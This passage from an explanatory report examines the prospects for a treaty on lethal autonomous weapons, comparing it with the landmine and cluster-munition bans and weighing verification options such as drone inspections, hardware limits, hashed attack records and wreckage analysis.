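| Adopted | 1997 | 2008 |
| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Stocks that members destroyed | More than 55 million mines | All declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions |
| Countries that have left | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

Both treaties also influenced countries that never joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, after orders fell and the weapons became politically awkward.

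But neither treaty stopped major powers from using the weapons when they thought they needed them. Russia has laid landmines and fired cluster munitions throughout its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has used both weapons too, and the United States sent it cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending landmines in 2024. The countries that have left the treaties are all on NATO's eastern side, close to Russia, and they decided they might need weapons their likely enemy had never given up.

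A treaty on autonomous weapons faces obstacles that the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did not. By the late 1990s many armies considered mines of limited use, whereas they now see autonomy as a growing advantage. Campaigners could also show governments thousands of people maimed by mines, while few documented deaths can yet be tied to autonomous weapons. However, armies have not yet bought autonomous weapons in large numbers, so a treaty now would require them to give up less than one in ten years might.

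Supporters of a treaty can also get around a veto by going to the UN General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. If a small group blocks a good draft on autonomous weapons in 2028, supporters could try the same, with the advantage that the major powers would have helped to write the draft.

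However, some supporters of a treaty don't want to leave the CCW. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because separate forums could deepen divisions. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE, told Reuters in March that some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere if the CCW failed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). The new mandate makes a treaty effort outside the CCW less likely before the end of 2028, because hesitant governments can say the CCW is still working on the problem.

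### Why inspectors can't just count

Under the expired New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base and check the number of warheads on a missile. Missiles are large and take years to build, so neither side could easily hide enough of them to matter.

An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone's camera and small computer whether the drone waits for a person to choose the target. For example, a change to a setting or a rule could switch Anduril's Altius drones between waiting for a person to choose and choosing targets themselves.

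Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, and 100 of them carry forbidden software. Inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the army had an hour's notice and could replace a drone's software in ten minutes, the inspectors would probably find nothing, even if they examined more drones. Armies would also be reluctant to show their targeting software to foreigners, who might learn how to fool it.

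A treaty could instead limit hardware that inspectors can see. Capping battery life at 15 minutes, for example, would limit how long a drone could hunt, whatever its software does. The treaty could also require a radio receiver so that an operator could call off an attack. These limits would reduce the harm a drone could do, but inspectors still couldn't tell whether a person or software chose the target. A receiver is also easy to remove before launch, and armies that face heavy jamming would dislike having to include one.

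Controls on components look less promising. Russia obtained the cheap, widely sold computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone despite export restrictions. Controls might raise the price or slow a large programme. But AI-guided drones need much the same parts as autonomous weapons, so a purchase would prove little about which of the two a country was building.

### Attack records

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and which commands the operator gave. The army would keep the record secret but send an international body a "hash", a short code that a computer calculates from the record. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different code, and nobody could reconstruct the record from the code.

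If someone later complained about an attack, the army would have to show inspectors the record. The inspectors would recalculate the code from the record and compare it with the one they had received. A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the army sent the code.

The codes would be easy to store. A common type takes up 32 bytes, so codes for two million attacks would fit into 64 megabytes. The army's records would take up far more space. If each contained 300 megabytes of video, two million would fill 600 terabytes, which is a lot, but a modern military could store it.

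A matching code would not prove that the original record was true. An army could invent an operator's command before calculating the code, or fail to record some attacks. Inspectors could look for missing records by comparing the army's list with attacks they knew about from other evidence. But a drone without a radio link, the type most likely to choose its own target, destroys its record when it explodes.

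Recording the settings before take-off would partly solve this. The record could contain the target types, the area, the time limit and a code identifying the drone's software. If a treaty limited drones to half an hour over a defined area, investigators could check whether the army had set those limits, even if the drone never sent back video. Investigators would still need other evidence that the drone had obeyed the limits.

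The GGE could write such a duty into its draft, but the September text is a poor start because it no longer mentions traceability.

### Inspecting the wreckage

Autonomous weapons are in one way easier to inspect than missiles in silos, because the evidence often lands in the victim's country and a team would need only the victim's permission to examine it. Ukrainian investigators learned a great deal from the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose software was not encrypted. If a neutral team had examined the wreckage, outsiders would not have to rely on one side's account.

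The next attacker can encrypt the software or make it erase itself. A treaty could require the accused country to produce its record and treat a refusal as evidence against it, but the country might still refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice. No member has done so, which suggests that governments hesitate to use even a strong right of inspection.

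Investigators would be more likely to expose a campaign than a single attack. If each forbidden attack had a 1% chance of leaving convincing evidence, the chance that at least one had left such evidence would be about 10% after ten attacks and 95% after 300. These figures assume that the attacks are independent, but an army that encrypted all its drones in the same way could avoid leaving evidence in any of them.

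### Rules without full verification

Supporters of a treaty reply that rules can change what armies do even if nobody can fully verify compliance. Most of the law of war works this way. Armies train soldiers to follow it, lawyers review weapons and plans, and courts can sometimes punish violations. The landmine treaty relies mainly on members' reports about themselves, yet those members have destroyed tens of millions of mines. The 1995 CCW protocol banning lasers designed to blind people has no inspectors, and such lasers have not become a normal weapon.

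The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a bad precedent. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. Blinding lasers were comparatively easy to ban, because armies had other ways to achieve the same military results.

How much verification a treaty needs therefore depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. A ban on all autonomous weapons would need a lot, because an army that secretly kept them could attack through jamming while its enemy could not. A ban on weapons that target people would need less. An army that broke it would gain some advantage against infantry, but its opponent could still legally use autonomous weapons against tanks and radars. Armies would also be less tempted to secretly break limits on area and time, because they have their own reasons not to let armed drones wander.

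Distrust of other countries is a better argument against a broad ban than against these narrower rules. It also wasn't the main argument opponents made in Geneva. In their September statements on the future of the talks, neither Russia nor the United States objected that a treaty would be impossible to verify.
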